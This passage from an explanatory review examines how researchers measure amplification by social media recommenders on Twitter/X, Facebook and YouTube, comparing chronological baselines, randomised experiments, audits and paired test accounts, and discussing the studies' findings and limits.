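For many outcomes, whom a user follows matters more than which feed they open. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) ran test accounts on Twitter around the November 2022 US midterm elections. Each account began by following one Senate candidate, then followed more accounts every day, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from people its existing contacts had retweeted. The accounts never liked or posted anything. Twice a day, a script recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's two feeds. The researchers analysed 18 accounts and about 90,500 tweets.

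They scored these tweets' authors from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed moved the average score 0.12 to the right. The average was 1.54 further right for accounts with mostly right-leaning networks than for those with mostly left-leaning ones, a difference almost 13 times as large. The effect of ranking also depended on an account's network. Accounts with right-leaning networks saw a false or unsupported election rumour in 14% of chronological sessions and 28% of ranked ones, while accounts with left-leaning networks rarely saw one in either feed.

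The comparison helps put the size of the ranking effect in context, but the two numbers measure the effects of different changes. Anyone can switch feeds in seconds, but few people replace their whole network with its political opposite. Twitter's suggestions had also helped to build half of these networks, so the network effect reflects not only personal choice.

Duskin and colleagues also found that a chronological feed can misrepresent the accounts it draws on. For accounts with left-leaning networks, the chronological feed was further left than the average account they followed. Their ranked feed was further right than the chronological feed, but did not differ significantly from the average of their networks. For these users, ranking amplified right-leaning authors relative to the chronological feed, but corrected that feed's lean relative to the accounts they followed. For accounts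 with neutral or right-leaning networks, the ranked feed was further right than both the chronological feed and the network average.

Changing the denominator could reverse a result even when the baseline stayed the same. For accounts with left-leaning networks, links to unreliable websites fell from 0.7% of tweets in the chronological feed to 0.1% in the ranked feed, but rose from 3.8% to 9.0% of all links. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the ranked feed showed far fewer links of any kind. The share of tweets measures how often a user meets such a link, while the share of links is better evidence of whether the ranking treats unreliable sites differently from other sites.

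### Which accounts gained

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from real users, and looked at which accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account in each feed. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Right-leaning commentators also gained exposure, while the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, the BBC and the satirical site *The Onion* were among the accounts that lost the most. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

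The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate each factor's contribution while holding the others constant. Accounts gained viewers in the ranked feed if Musk had replied to or retweeted them, or if their tweets provoked conflict. They lost viewers if they posted more about politics or had the verification marks for businesses and governments. With these factors held constant, being right-leaning made no difference, but left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones.

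The ranking may still have amplified the right despite this result. Users saw more of right-leaning accounts, and the regression suggests that Musk's attention was a reason. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if politics had played no part. If attention from the platform's owner made an account more visible, controlling for it leaves out one way the platform may have favoured the right. The regression is better evidence against the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded accounts simply for being right-wing.

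The evidence is also only correlational. The factors together explained about a quarter of the variation between accounts. A language model labeled which tweets were conflict-stirring, and its labels agreed only moderately well with a human check of 200 tweets.

The finding that government accounts lost viewers in February 2023 seems to conflict with earlier results. Huszár and colleagues found that legislators from every party gained reach in 2020. In November 2022, Duskin and colleagues found that politicians' tweets made up 2.9% of the chronological feed and 5.4% of the ranked one. But the studies differ in period, country and method, and a politician's account may not have a government verification mark, so using the same baseline isn't enough to make the results comparable.

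### Frequent posters and follow lists

A chronological feed favours frequent posters, so using it as the baseline can make a ranked feed look as if it suppresses them. Suppose a user follows ten accounts, one of which posts 91 times a day while the others post once each. The busy account takes up 91% of the chronological feed. If a ranked feed cuts its share to 50%, its measured amplification is −45%. If the baseline were instead an equal share for each account, or 10%, the same ranked feed would amplify the busy account by 400%.

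Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, measured how amplification varied with posting frequency, using feeds recorded by 463 volunteers' browser extensions in March and early April 2023. For each group of followed accounts, they compared its share of the tweets a volunteer saw with its share of everything the followed accounts had published over two weeks. For accounts that posted fewer than 1.4 times a week, the share seen was 162.4% higher than the share published. For those that posted more than ten times a day, it was 21.8% lower. Researchers who find a group amplified relative to a chronological feed should therefore check how often its members post. If one party's politicians tweet less than another's, ranking could appear to favour them when it is only undoing the advantage that a chronological feed gives to frequent posters.

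Twitter's ranking raised the visibility of accounts that posted little, on average, but it also concentrated attention on a small number of accounts. The most active tenth of the accounts that volunteers followed published just over half of the tweets, while the most visible tenth received more than 70% of the views. The most visible accounts weren't necessarily the ones that posted most.

The baseline also depends on whom the user follows. When researchers record both feeds from the same account, both feeds use the same follow list, so the comparison misses any effect that past ranking had on that list, as in Lum and Lazovich's simulation. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In Twitter's experiment, the control group had never had a ranked feed. If four years of ranking had led other users to follow more politicians, that would have raised the politicians' ratios. Twitter's experiment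 can therefore include an effect of ranking that a same-account comparison leaves out, even though both use a chronological baseline.

### Ordering and candidate pool

Much of what users see in a ranked feed comes from accounts they don't follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, estimate that such posts make up about half of the For You feed, up from 37% in 2023. A simple comparison with a chronological feed mixes the effect of adding these posts with the effect of reordering.

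Researchers can roughly separate the two effects by recording whether the user follows each author. In the earlier invented example, hostile politics made up 12% of the ranked feed and 8% of the chronological one, a ratio of +50%. Suppose half of the ranked feed came from followed accounts, and 10% of those posts were hostile, compared with 14% of the posts added from other accounts. For followed accounts alone, the ratio would be +25%. Selecting and ordering their posts would then account for half of the increase, and the added posts for the rest.

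This split is only approximate, because posts from followed and unfollowed accounts compete for the same places in the ranked feed. If that feed were limited to followed accounts, more posts from those accounts would fill the gaps, and they might be milder. A platform could test this directly by running its ranking model on followed accounts only. Retweets also make the split less exact, because they bring unfollowed accounts into chronological feeds. In the data that Efstratiou and colleagues used, about two-fifths of the accounts that appeared in people's chronological feeds were ones they did not follow.

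Bouchaud and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of selection and ordering by calculating amplification only for tweets from followed accounts. Toxic tweets were amplified by 48.7%, so ranking can amplify toxicity without adding strangers' posts. In the AI-agent audit, which used the same toxicity software, amplification was 39.2% for the whole feed. The difference between the two figures is not the effect of the added posts, because the studies involved different users in different years.

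Tweets by far-right authors were 4.2 times as common among the posts added to far-left volunteers' feeds as among the tweets of accounts they followed, and 3.7 times as common for left and centre-left volunteers. An analysis limited to followed accounts would have missed this difference. Bouchaud and colleagues declined to call it amplification because they saw no neutral baseline for posts by people the user had not chosen to follow.

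Ye and colleagues addressed the same problem with a different baseline. They ran 120 test accounts on X in October and November 2024, in four equal groups. One group followed left-leaning media and Democrats, one right-leaning media and Republicans, one a balanced mixture, and one nobody. The balanced accounts were the baseline for posts from outside the followed network. Compared with them, both partisan groups saw more of the authors who shared their politics and fewer of those who did not. This comparison detects how recommendations change with a user's politics, but not a lean that affects all users equally, because that would raise exposure to the favored side in the balanced accounts too.

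### Why researchers still use it

The strongest practical argument for the chronological baseline is that researchers can observe it directly. They can open both feeds from one account within minutes and record what they contain, without simulating a platform or guessing at its code.

Users can also choose between the feeds, which makes the result directly relevant to them. Switching tabs on X changes both the ordering and the added posts, so a comparison that combines the two suits someone deciding which tab to open. The For You figure of 39% more toxic posts measures that combined effect. Combining them becomes a problem when a researcher attributes the whole effect to the ranking model, or when a regulator wants to know which part of the system to change.

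Finally, companies can assign the chronological feed at random, as Twitter did. With enough users, the two groups will start with the same interests and politics on average, so a difference between them is unlikely to arise because one group already wanted more politics. A paired comparison also controls for the user, but it records what a feed would show at one moment, while an experiment can capture how people respond to the feed over time. In a randomised experiment by Bandy and Lazovich, which Duskin and colleagues describe, marginally abusive tweets made up a smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, yet people with ranked feeds saw more of them in total. A study that compared only the top of each feed would have missed that increase.

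The common baseline also allows results to be compared across years. Right-leaning politicians or authors gained from ranking in Twitter's experiment in 2020, among passive test accounts in 2022, in real users' feeds in 2023 and among AI-run accounts in 2024. Studies with such different methods are unlikely to share the same error in sampling or labelling, but they could share a bias that comes from the baseline, for example if right-leaning accounts posted less often. Ye and colleagues' accounts that followed nobody offer a partial check, because they had no follow list for a chronological feed to draw on. Their For You feeds also leaned right, although calling that a bias requires another baseline, such as an even split between the parties. However, among Bouchaud and colleagues' mostly French volunteers, ranking amplified the left-wing accounts that left-leaning users followed and reduced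 the visibility of the right-wing accounts they followed.

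## When the baseline changes during the study

A comparison that is sound at the start of a study can go wrong if one side of it changes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that hostile political posts make up 12% of a ranked feed and 8% of a chronological one, an amplification ratio of +50%. Halfway through the study, the platform starts demoting hostile posts, and their share of the ranked feed falls to 8%. The ratio for the second half is zero, so averaging over the whole study gives +25%, which is not the ratio for either half.

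A chronological feed used as a baseline changes when the accounts a user follows start posting about an election, or when the user follows someone new. If the user found the new account through the ranked feed, the system under study has altered the baseline that researchers are using to judge it.

### The 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run a set of experiments with outside academics. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the design. The researchers recruited American adults in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds, and asked them to complete five surveys and share their activity on the platform. About 23,000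 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), where Guess works. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first while a control group kept the ranked feed.

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. It also contained more political content. This means that, relative to a chronological baseline, the ranked feed deamplified untrustworthy sources by about 40% and amplified uncivil content by nearly 100%.

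These changes in content had almost no measurable effect on attitudes. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and liked and commented less. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt about the opposing party, how far apart they were on issues, what they knew about the election, or whether they voted.

This doesn't prove that ranking has no political effect. Three months may be too short, and, as in Twitter's experiment, people in the chronological group still saw posts that others had passed on from ranked feeds. The chronological feed also had more content from untrustworthy sources but less incivility. Both are suspected causes of polarisation, so their effects could have cancelled out. Milli and colleagues add that if people change what they post because ranking rewards it, the experiment could not detect this, since the change reaches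 both groups. Neil Malhotra, who co-authored the study, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the role of social media may be overstated, but that the results don't rule out a polarising effect in earlier years.

### Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed changed during those three months. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation.

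Guess and colleagues tested what a chronological feed would change, so their control condition was the ranked feed, which Meta altered during the study. An amplification claim uses the chronological feed as the baseline instead, but the problem is the same, because the reported difference applies to an unusual version of the ranking.

To estimate how much the changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often Facebook users viewed links to news sites. They counted a site as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings service, rated its factual reporting mixed or worse. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The results were similar with ratings from another service, NewsGuard. In the experiment, the ranked feed had contained 40.9%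 less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

Those who replied conceded little. *Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues accepted that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its ranking in another way, but maintained that the findings hold. Their original article had included a similar caveat about other ranking systems. Meta responded that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. *Science* published an editorial on the problem, but its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted, according to a *Wall Street Journal* extract in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

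### How much the changes could explain

Part of the original result still holds because of random assignment. Both groups went through the same three months, including the election, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect of Facebook's ranking in that period, with the emergency changes in place, but not of its effect in an ordinary month.

We can roughly estimate the ordinary figure by assuming that the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed stayed constant, and that the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from election day, for the last 51 of the study's 91 days.

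| Assumption about the emergency changes | Untrustworthy content in the ordinary ranked feed, relative to the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| They had no effect | −41% |
| They cut it by 24% from 3 November | −32% |
| They cut it by 24% throughout the study | −22% |

In every row, ordinary ranking still deamplifies untrustworthy sources. Changes that began on election day would explain the whole gap only if they had cut the ranked feed's share by about 73%, three times the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Graham's statement that the reported reduction was "likely due to the algorithmic changes" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

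The calculation could still be quite inaccurate. The 24% comes from links to news sites viewed by Facebook users in general, whereas the experiment counted all posts by sources that had at least two reports against them. The 24% also comes from a comparison over time with no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of the news. If false claims about voter fraud surged after the election, the changes must have removed more than 24% to produce the drop. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes is not public, so some may have begun earlier.

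Other evidence on the November changes is mixed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers after Facebook's intervention but little effect on their traffic from month to month.

This evidence doesn't settle how the changes affected the attitude results. The changes removed untrustworthy news from the ranked feed, which widened the gap between the two groups and should have made an effect on attitudes easier to detect. But if they also removed inflammatory political posts, they narrowed the gap in incivility, which should have made an effect harder to detect. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure incivility or attitudes.

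### Switching the ranking on and off on X

Everyone in the Facebook experiment had already been using ranked feeds, so it could only test the effect of turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning it off and turning it on. In July 2023, the researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. About 76% of the participants were already using the ranked For You feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

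The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed there. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6* |
| Prioritises issues that matter to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9* |
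| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0* |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8* |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2* |

Switching X's ranking algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had not expected such a one-sided result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing party.

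The part of the experiment that switched the ranking off was three times as large as the part that switched it on, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching it off had no effect. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who gained the ranking moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If the process were reversible, people who lost it should have moved about as far the other way. Their estimated change was 0.02 in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a margin of error of less than 0.05.

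The experiment also has a weakness, because people had chosen their own starting feeds. Those who began on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each column of the table but not between the columns. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on measured characteristics, the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to a ranked one.

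### How followed accounts outlast the ranked feed

Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation for the asymmetry is that people keep following the accounts they discover through the ranking. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and chronological feeds for several hundred participants. In the ranked feed, conservative posts were 20% more common, liberal posts 3% and posts by political activists 27%, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who gained the ranked feed then began to follow more conservative activists. People who lost it did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so their chronological feed still showed posts from accounts they had found earlier.

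The researchers checked this by comparing only chronological feeds. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the ranking than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a relative increase of 60%. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because few people ran the extension.

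This is direct evidence for a problem that Lum and Lazovich could only simulate. An increase of 9 points, or 60%, implies that the share rose from about 15% to about 24%. If 30% of the posts in the ranked feed were conservative throughout, a researcher who compared the two feeds before anyone had followed new accounts would report amplification of 100%. The same comparison seven weeks later would give 25%, even though the ranking was no more balanced, because part of its effect would now be included in the baseline.

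The same mechanism may help explain why the Facebook experiment found no effects on attitudes. A chronological Facebook feed draws on all the friends, pages and groups a person has accumulated, and Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that this collection works well only when the feed is ranked. Because the experiment switched off ranking in September 2020, it showed the effect of sorting an existing collection by time, but not what people would have followed or believed if Facebook had never ranked their feeds.

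But the explanation is less certain for Facebook than for X, because the Facebook researchers did not test switching the ranking on, the platforms differ, and X's owner has political aims of his own. Even on X, following accounts probably explains only part of the result. Switching the ranking off brought people more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but their opinions still didn't change. Opinions shaped by a feed may persist after the feed changes.

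### Dating the comparison and logging changes

Researchers who report an amplification figure should give the dates on which they recorded the system's output and the baseline. The simplest way to protect against a changing baseline is to record both at the same time, as Efstratiou and colleagues did when they compared the contents of the same user's two feeds. If they had compared a ranked feed from October with a chronological feed from December, the result would have reflected two months of changes in the news as well as the effect of ranking. Even with simultaneous recording, the figure may no longer hold if the ranking changes the following week.

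With its dates and known changes included, the Facebook result might read, "Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, while Meta was making emergency changes to its ranking, Facebook's ranked feed showed 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed." This wording would have prevented much of the dispute. The dates also show how old the finding is. Munger complains in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the study was already historical when it appeared, because Instagram had moved to a much more heavily ranked feed in 2021 to compete with TikTok. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the Meta project, and Jenny Allen warn in NYU CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings.

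Researchers should also keep a log of changes to the platform, including new ranking rules, moderation policies and default settings. Talaga and colleagues, for example, collected 399 policy announcements by Facebook and Meta from 2016 to 2025, along with 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and the reactions to them. They used a statistical method to search for dates on which the pattern of reactions changed, then compared those dates with the announcements. Reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while Meta repeatedly announced that it was demoting news and political content. Reactions rose again around the time Meta ended the policy in January 2025.

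A match between a drop and an announcement is weak evidence by itself. With 399 announcements in nine years, about one every eight days, almost any drop will have an announcement nearby. A platform may also change its ranking well before it announces the change. Talaga and colleagues' method placed one of the sharpest drops at 11 April 2022, about six weeks before the announcement they matched it with.

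The more convincing evidence comes from 21 non-news pages, such as those of restaurant chains and sports leagues. Reactions to their posts rose over the same years, so a general decline in Facebook use is an unlikely explanation. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, but outsiders can count them without Meta's help. A researcher running any long study could track a few pages unrelated to its topic.

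No log made from public statements will be complete. Gauthier and colleagues list unannounced changes by X among their study's limitations, and Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. Researchers can also run the ranking themselves. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds and moderation tools for real users. Researchers who supply both of the feeds being compared know when either one changes, although they don't control the rest of the platform. Their results would describe the effect of their own ranking, not the one used by Facebook or X.

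### Repeating the baseline and switching both ways

A single measurement of the baseline can't show whether it is changing. Researchers should measure it at the start, at regular intervals and at the end, and calculate a separate ratio for each period. This takes little extra work in a randomised experiment, because the two groups remain comparable in every period as long as similar people drop out of each. If Guess and colleagues had published separate estimates for the 40 days before the election on 3 November and the 51 days from election day on, readers could have seen whether the gap in untrustworthy content widened.

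When a chronological baseline changes, a few test accounts with fixed follow lists can help show why. If their chronological feeds change along with those of real users, the followed accounts are posting different things. If only the real users' feeds change, the users are probably following different accounts. Researchers can then report two ratios, one using each user's current follow list and one using the list from the first day. The first compares the two tabs a user can choose between today. The second also counts what the ranking has added to the follow list since the study began. It will include accounts that users found in other ways, unless a control group shows how many those were.

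Testing in both directions requires four groups: people who stay on the chronological feed, people who switch from it to the ranked feed, people who stay on the ranked feed, and people who switch from it to the chronological feed. If turning the ranked feed on and turning it off have equal and opposite effects, the outcome probably depends on which feed people currently use. If only turning it on has an effect, researchers should look for something that persists after it is turned off, and compare the groups' follow lists and chronological feeds at the end of the study, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

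Ideally, researchers would also randomize which feed people start with. They can do this with new test accounts by giving half of them a ranked feed and half a chronological one for several weeks, then switching half of each group. Test accounts have no opinions to measure, but researchers can use them to measure how long an early period of ranking continues to affect a feed. For real people, the closest equivalent is a group that a platform has kept off ranking from the beginning, as Twitter did with its control group in 2016.

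## Separating the recommender from the user's own preferences

Because a chronological feed isn't a realistic baseline for YouTube, researchers usually ask whether viewers would have chosen the same videos on their own. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be among the most powerful radicalising forces of the century, and the company has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time. Whether the recommender is responsible for extreme viewing depends on what viewers would have watched without it.

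In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to recommend less of what it calls borderline content. The studies below came later, so they can't establish whether critics were right about the older system.

### Why audits and viewing records disagreed

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 test accounts. Each account watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. A script then recorded the account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which well-known political figures the people who shared it followed on Twitter.

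The homepages largely matched the training. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. The videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. Their average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic changed more clearly, rising from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of accounts received at least one such recommendation.

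The 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", but the published article found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. Audits also disagree about which way the recommendations lean politically. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing lean, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 accounts, reports the opposite.

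Studies of real viewers gave a different impression. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults between July and December 2020. A browser extension saved each YouTube page, so the researchers could see what the site recommended as well as what people watched. They used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and extremist ones, such as white supremacist channels.

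Only 15.4% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6.1% from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of views of extremist videos, and subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9% of views of alternative videos. Yet subscribers were only about half of the people who watched any extremist video, and about two-fifths of those who watched any alternative one.

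Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video's channel was of a more extreme type than the one they had been watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
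| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Under the last two conditions, a subscription counts as a sign that the person already wanted the videos. These conditions are much of the reason rabbit holes look rare, although the drop is smaller when measured in people. About two-fifths of those who ever followed such a recommendation did so at least once under all four conditions. Chen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

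About half the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example from a search engine or another social network. But about 41% of visits to other videos did too, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that viewers' own preferences, rather than the recommender, led them to the alternative and extremist videos. Also, 47.9% of the recommendations beside alternative videos were for other alternative videos.

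The audit and the viewing records can both be correct because they measured different things. Haroon and colleagues counted what YouTube offered to accounts that accepted every suggestion, while Chen and colleagues counted what people watched when they could decline. Neither study had the baseline needed to show amplification. The rise from 1.2% to 2.5% is an increase of 108% relative to the start of the trail, but YouTube's recommender produced that starting point too. Chen and colleagues' 0.01% describes what they observed, with nothing to compare it to.

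### A simulation of blind and choosing users

The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, mentioned earlier, reproduces both findings with a single recommender. It works as follows:

1. The model contains 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Each video has a fixed value, or utility, to each user. Far-left and far-right videos have high utility only for the few users at that end of the range.
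2. The recommender compares viewing records, finds the ten users most similar to the person it is serving, and scores each unseen video by how many of those neighbours have watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches. This is a simple form of collaborative filtering.
3. Users make about 60 choices each. Every time, the recommender offers 20 videos, and the user is more likely to pick one with higher utility. This fills the recommender's records.
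4. The researchers take one user at a time, erase that user's record, insert a single starting video and let the user begin again.

In one version of the last step, users ignore their preferences and pick at random from the 20 videos, like the accounts in an audit. Whichever video they start with, they see more and more far-left and far-right videos. For those who start with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far-right videos make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so a researcher using random picks from the catalogue as the baseline would report amplification of roughly 36% by the end.

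In the other version, users choose according to utility. The baseline is what they would watch if they could choose from the whole catalogue in the same way, without a recommender:

*Baseline share of a topic* = utility to the user of all videos on the topic ÷ utility to the user of all videos in the catalogue

If left-wing videos would make up 25% of what a user watches without a recommender, and they make up 50% with one, the recommender has amplified them by 100%. On average, users chose far-left and far-right videos less than they would have without a recommender, whatever video they started from. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose them.

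Blind clicking affects later recommendations because the recommender learns from clicks. A user who clicks on a far-right video by chance begins to resemble the few people who like such videos, so the recommender shows that user more of what those people watched. Skipping the video does not create this resemblance.

Several assumptions produce the reversal. Extreme videos must be niche, so that most users get little from them. Their politics are irrelevant, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. The recommender has also learned only from users who chose by preference, and users' preferences never change, however many extreme videos they watch. The baseline also assumes that people without a recommender could choose from the entire catalogue. Real viewers would have to rely on searches, subscriptions and links, and might never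 find a niche video they would have liked. A baseline built on those routes could contain fewer extreme videos, which would make deamplification less likely.

The researchers tried only one set of parameters and compared their result to an existence proof. Their result shows that an audit can find a drift towards extreme videos on a system that deamplifies them for its actual users, but not that YouTube is such a system. The paradox is also weaker now than when they wrote, because they were responding to a preprint by Haroon and colleagues whose claim about growing extremity was later revised.

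### Paired accounts with a real person's history

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on YouTube itself by giving test accounts the viewing histories of real people. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers selected 125 sequences of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost entirely centrist channels and 93 from people who watched far-right ones, including 17 from the heaviest viewers.

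For each sequence, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Its three twins followed the recommender by a fixed rule. One always took the top "up next" video, another picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times per sequence and calculated:

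*Gap* = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos the twin watched

A positive gap means the person's own viewing was further right than the recommendations. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widened as people's histories became more partisan. For the heaviest far-right viewers, all three rules led to noticeably more moderate videos. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty more such videos would add 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation on their scale. The model explained only 3% to 7% of the variation between videos, so this average tendency predicts little about any one recommendation.

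Further tests supported the main result. The gap stayed steady over the 60 steps. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left viewers, and for accounts that subscribed to the three channels a heavy far-right viewer visited most. They also found that people who watched a burst of far-right videos just before the twins separated went on to watch more partisan videos than their twins did. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in the viewer's interests and did not set off a run of extreme recommendations.

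A second experiment tested what happens when someone loses interest in extreme videos. Accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist person's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage changed more slowly. Its recommendations became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones remained 90 videos after the switch, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

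The two experiments give different results when the baseline is the user's current preferences. YouTube showed heavy far-right viewers less partisan content than they watched, but its homepage kept showing far-right videos to accounts whose recent history contained hardly any. An average across all users would hide the second group, who may have the best reason to complain.

The people chose their videos in 2021 and 2022, a period that included the US midterm elections, but the twin accounts received their recommendations in early 2023, so part of the gap could come from a change in the news. The twin accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers scored whole channels, so an unusually mild or extreme video received the same score as the rest of its channel.

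### Preferences that the recommender helped to form

Hosseinmardi says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People* that the gap "corresponds to an intrinsic preference of users" for partisan content. The experiment can't show that the preference is intrinsic, because the people in the Nielsen panel had used YouTube before the study began, and YouTube's recommendations may have helped form the tastes that now serve as the baseline.

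Chen and colleagues found that people who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more alternative and extremist videos in 2020, which suggests that the attitude came first. But they acknowledge that YouTube could have introduced some of these people to such videos before the survey. Anyone won over by the older recommender might also have already subscribed to the channels, and their later viewing would then not count as a rabbit hole. The effect of past recommendations can therefore be mistaken for users' own preferences.

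The paired accounts have a related problem. The real person watched the 60 videos while YouTube was showing recommendations, so the videos don't show what that person would have watched without a recommender. Haroon and colleagues' preprint cites an earlier study in which Hosseinmardi and colleagues traced 31.8% of views of extreme videos to video recommendations and another 8.5% to the homepage. When a viewer picks the one extreme video from a list of 20, the method counts the choice as preference, even if the viewer would never have found the video otherwise.

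An invented viewer shows how much this can matter:

| What the viewer or twin watches | Share of extreme videos |
|---|---|
| The viewer, using YouTube as usual | 20% |
| The twin, following recommendations by rule | 12% |
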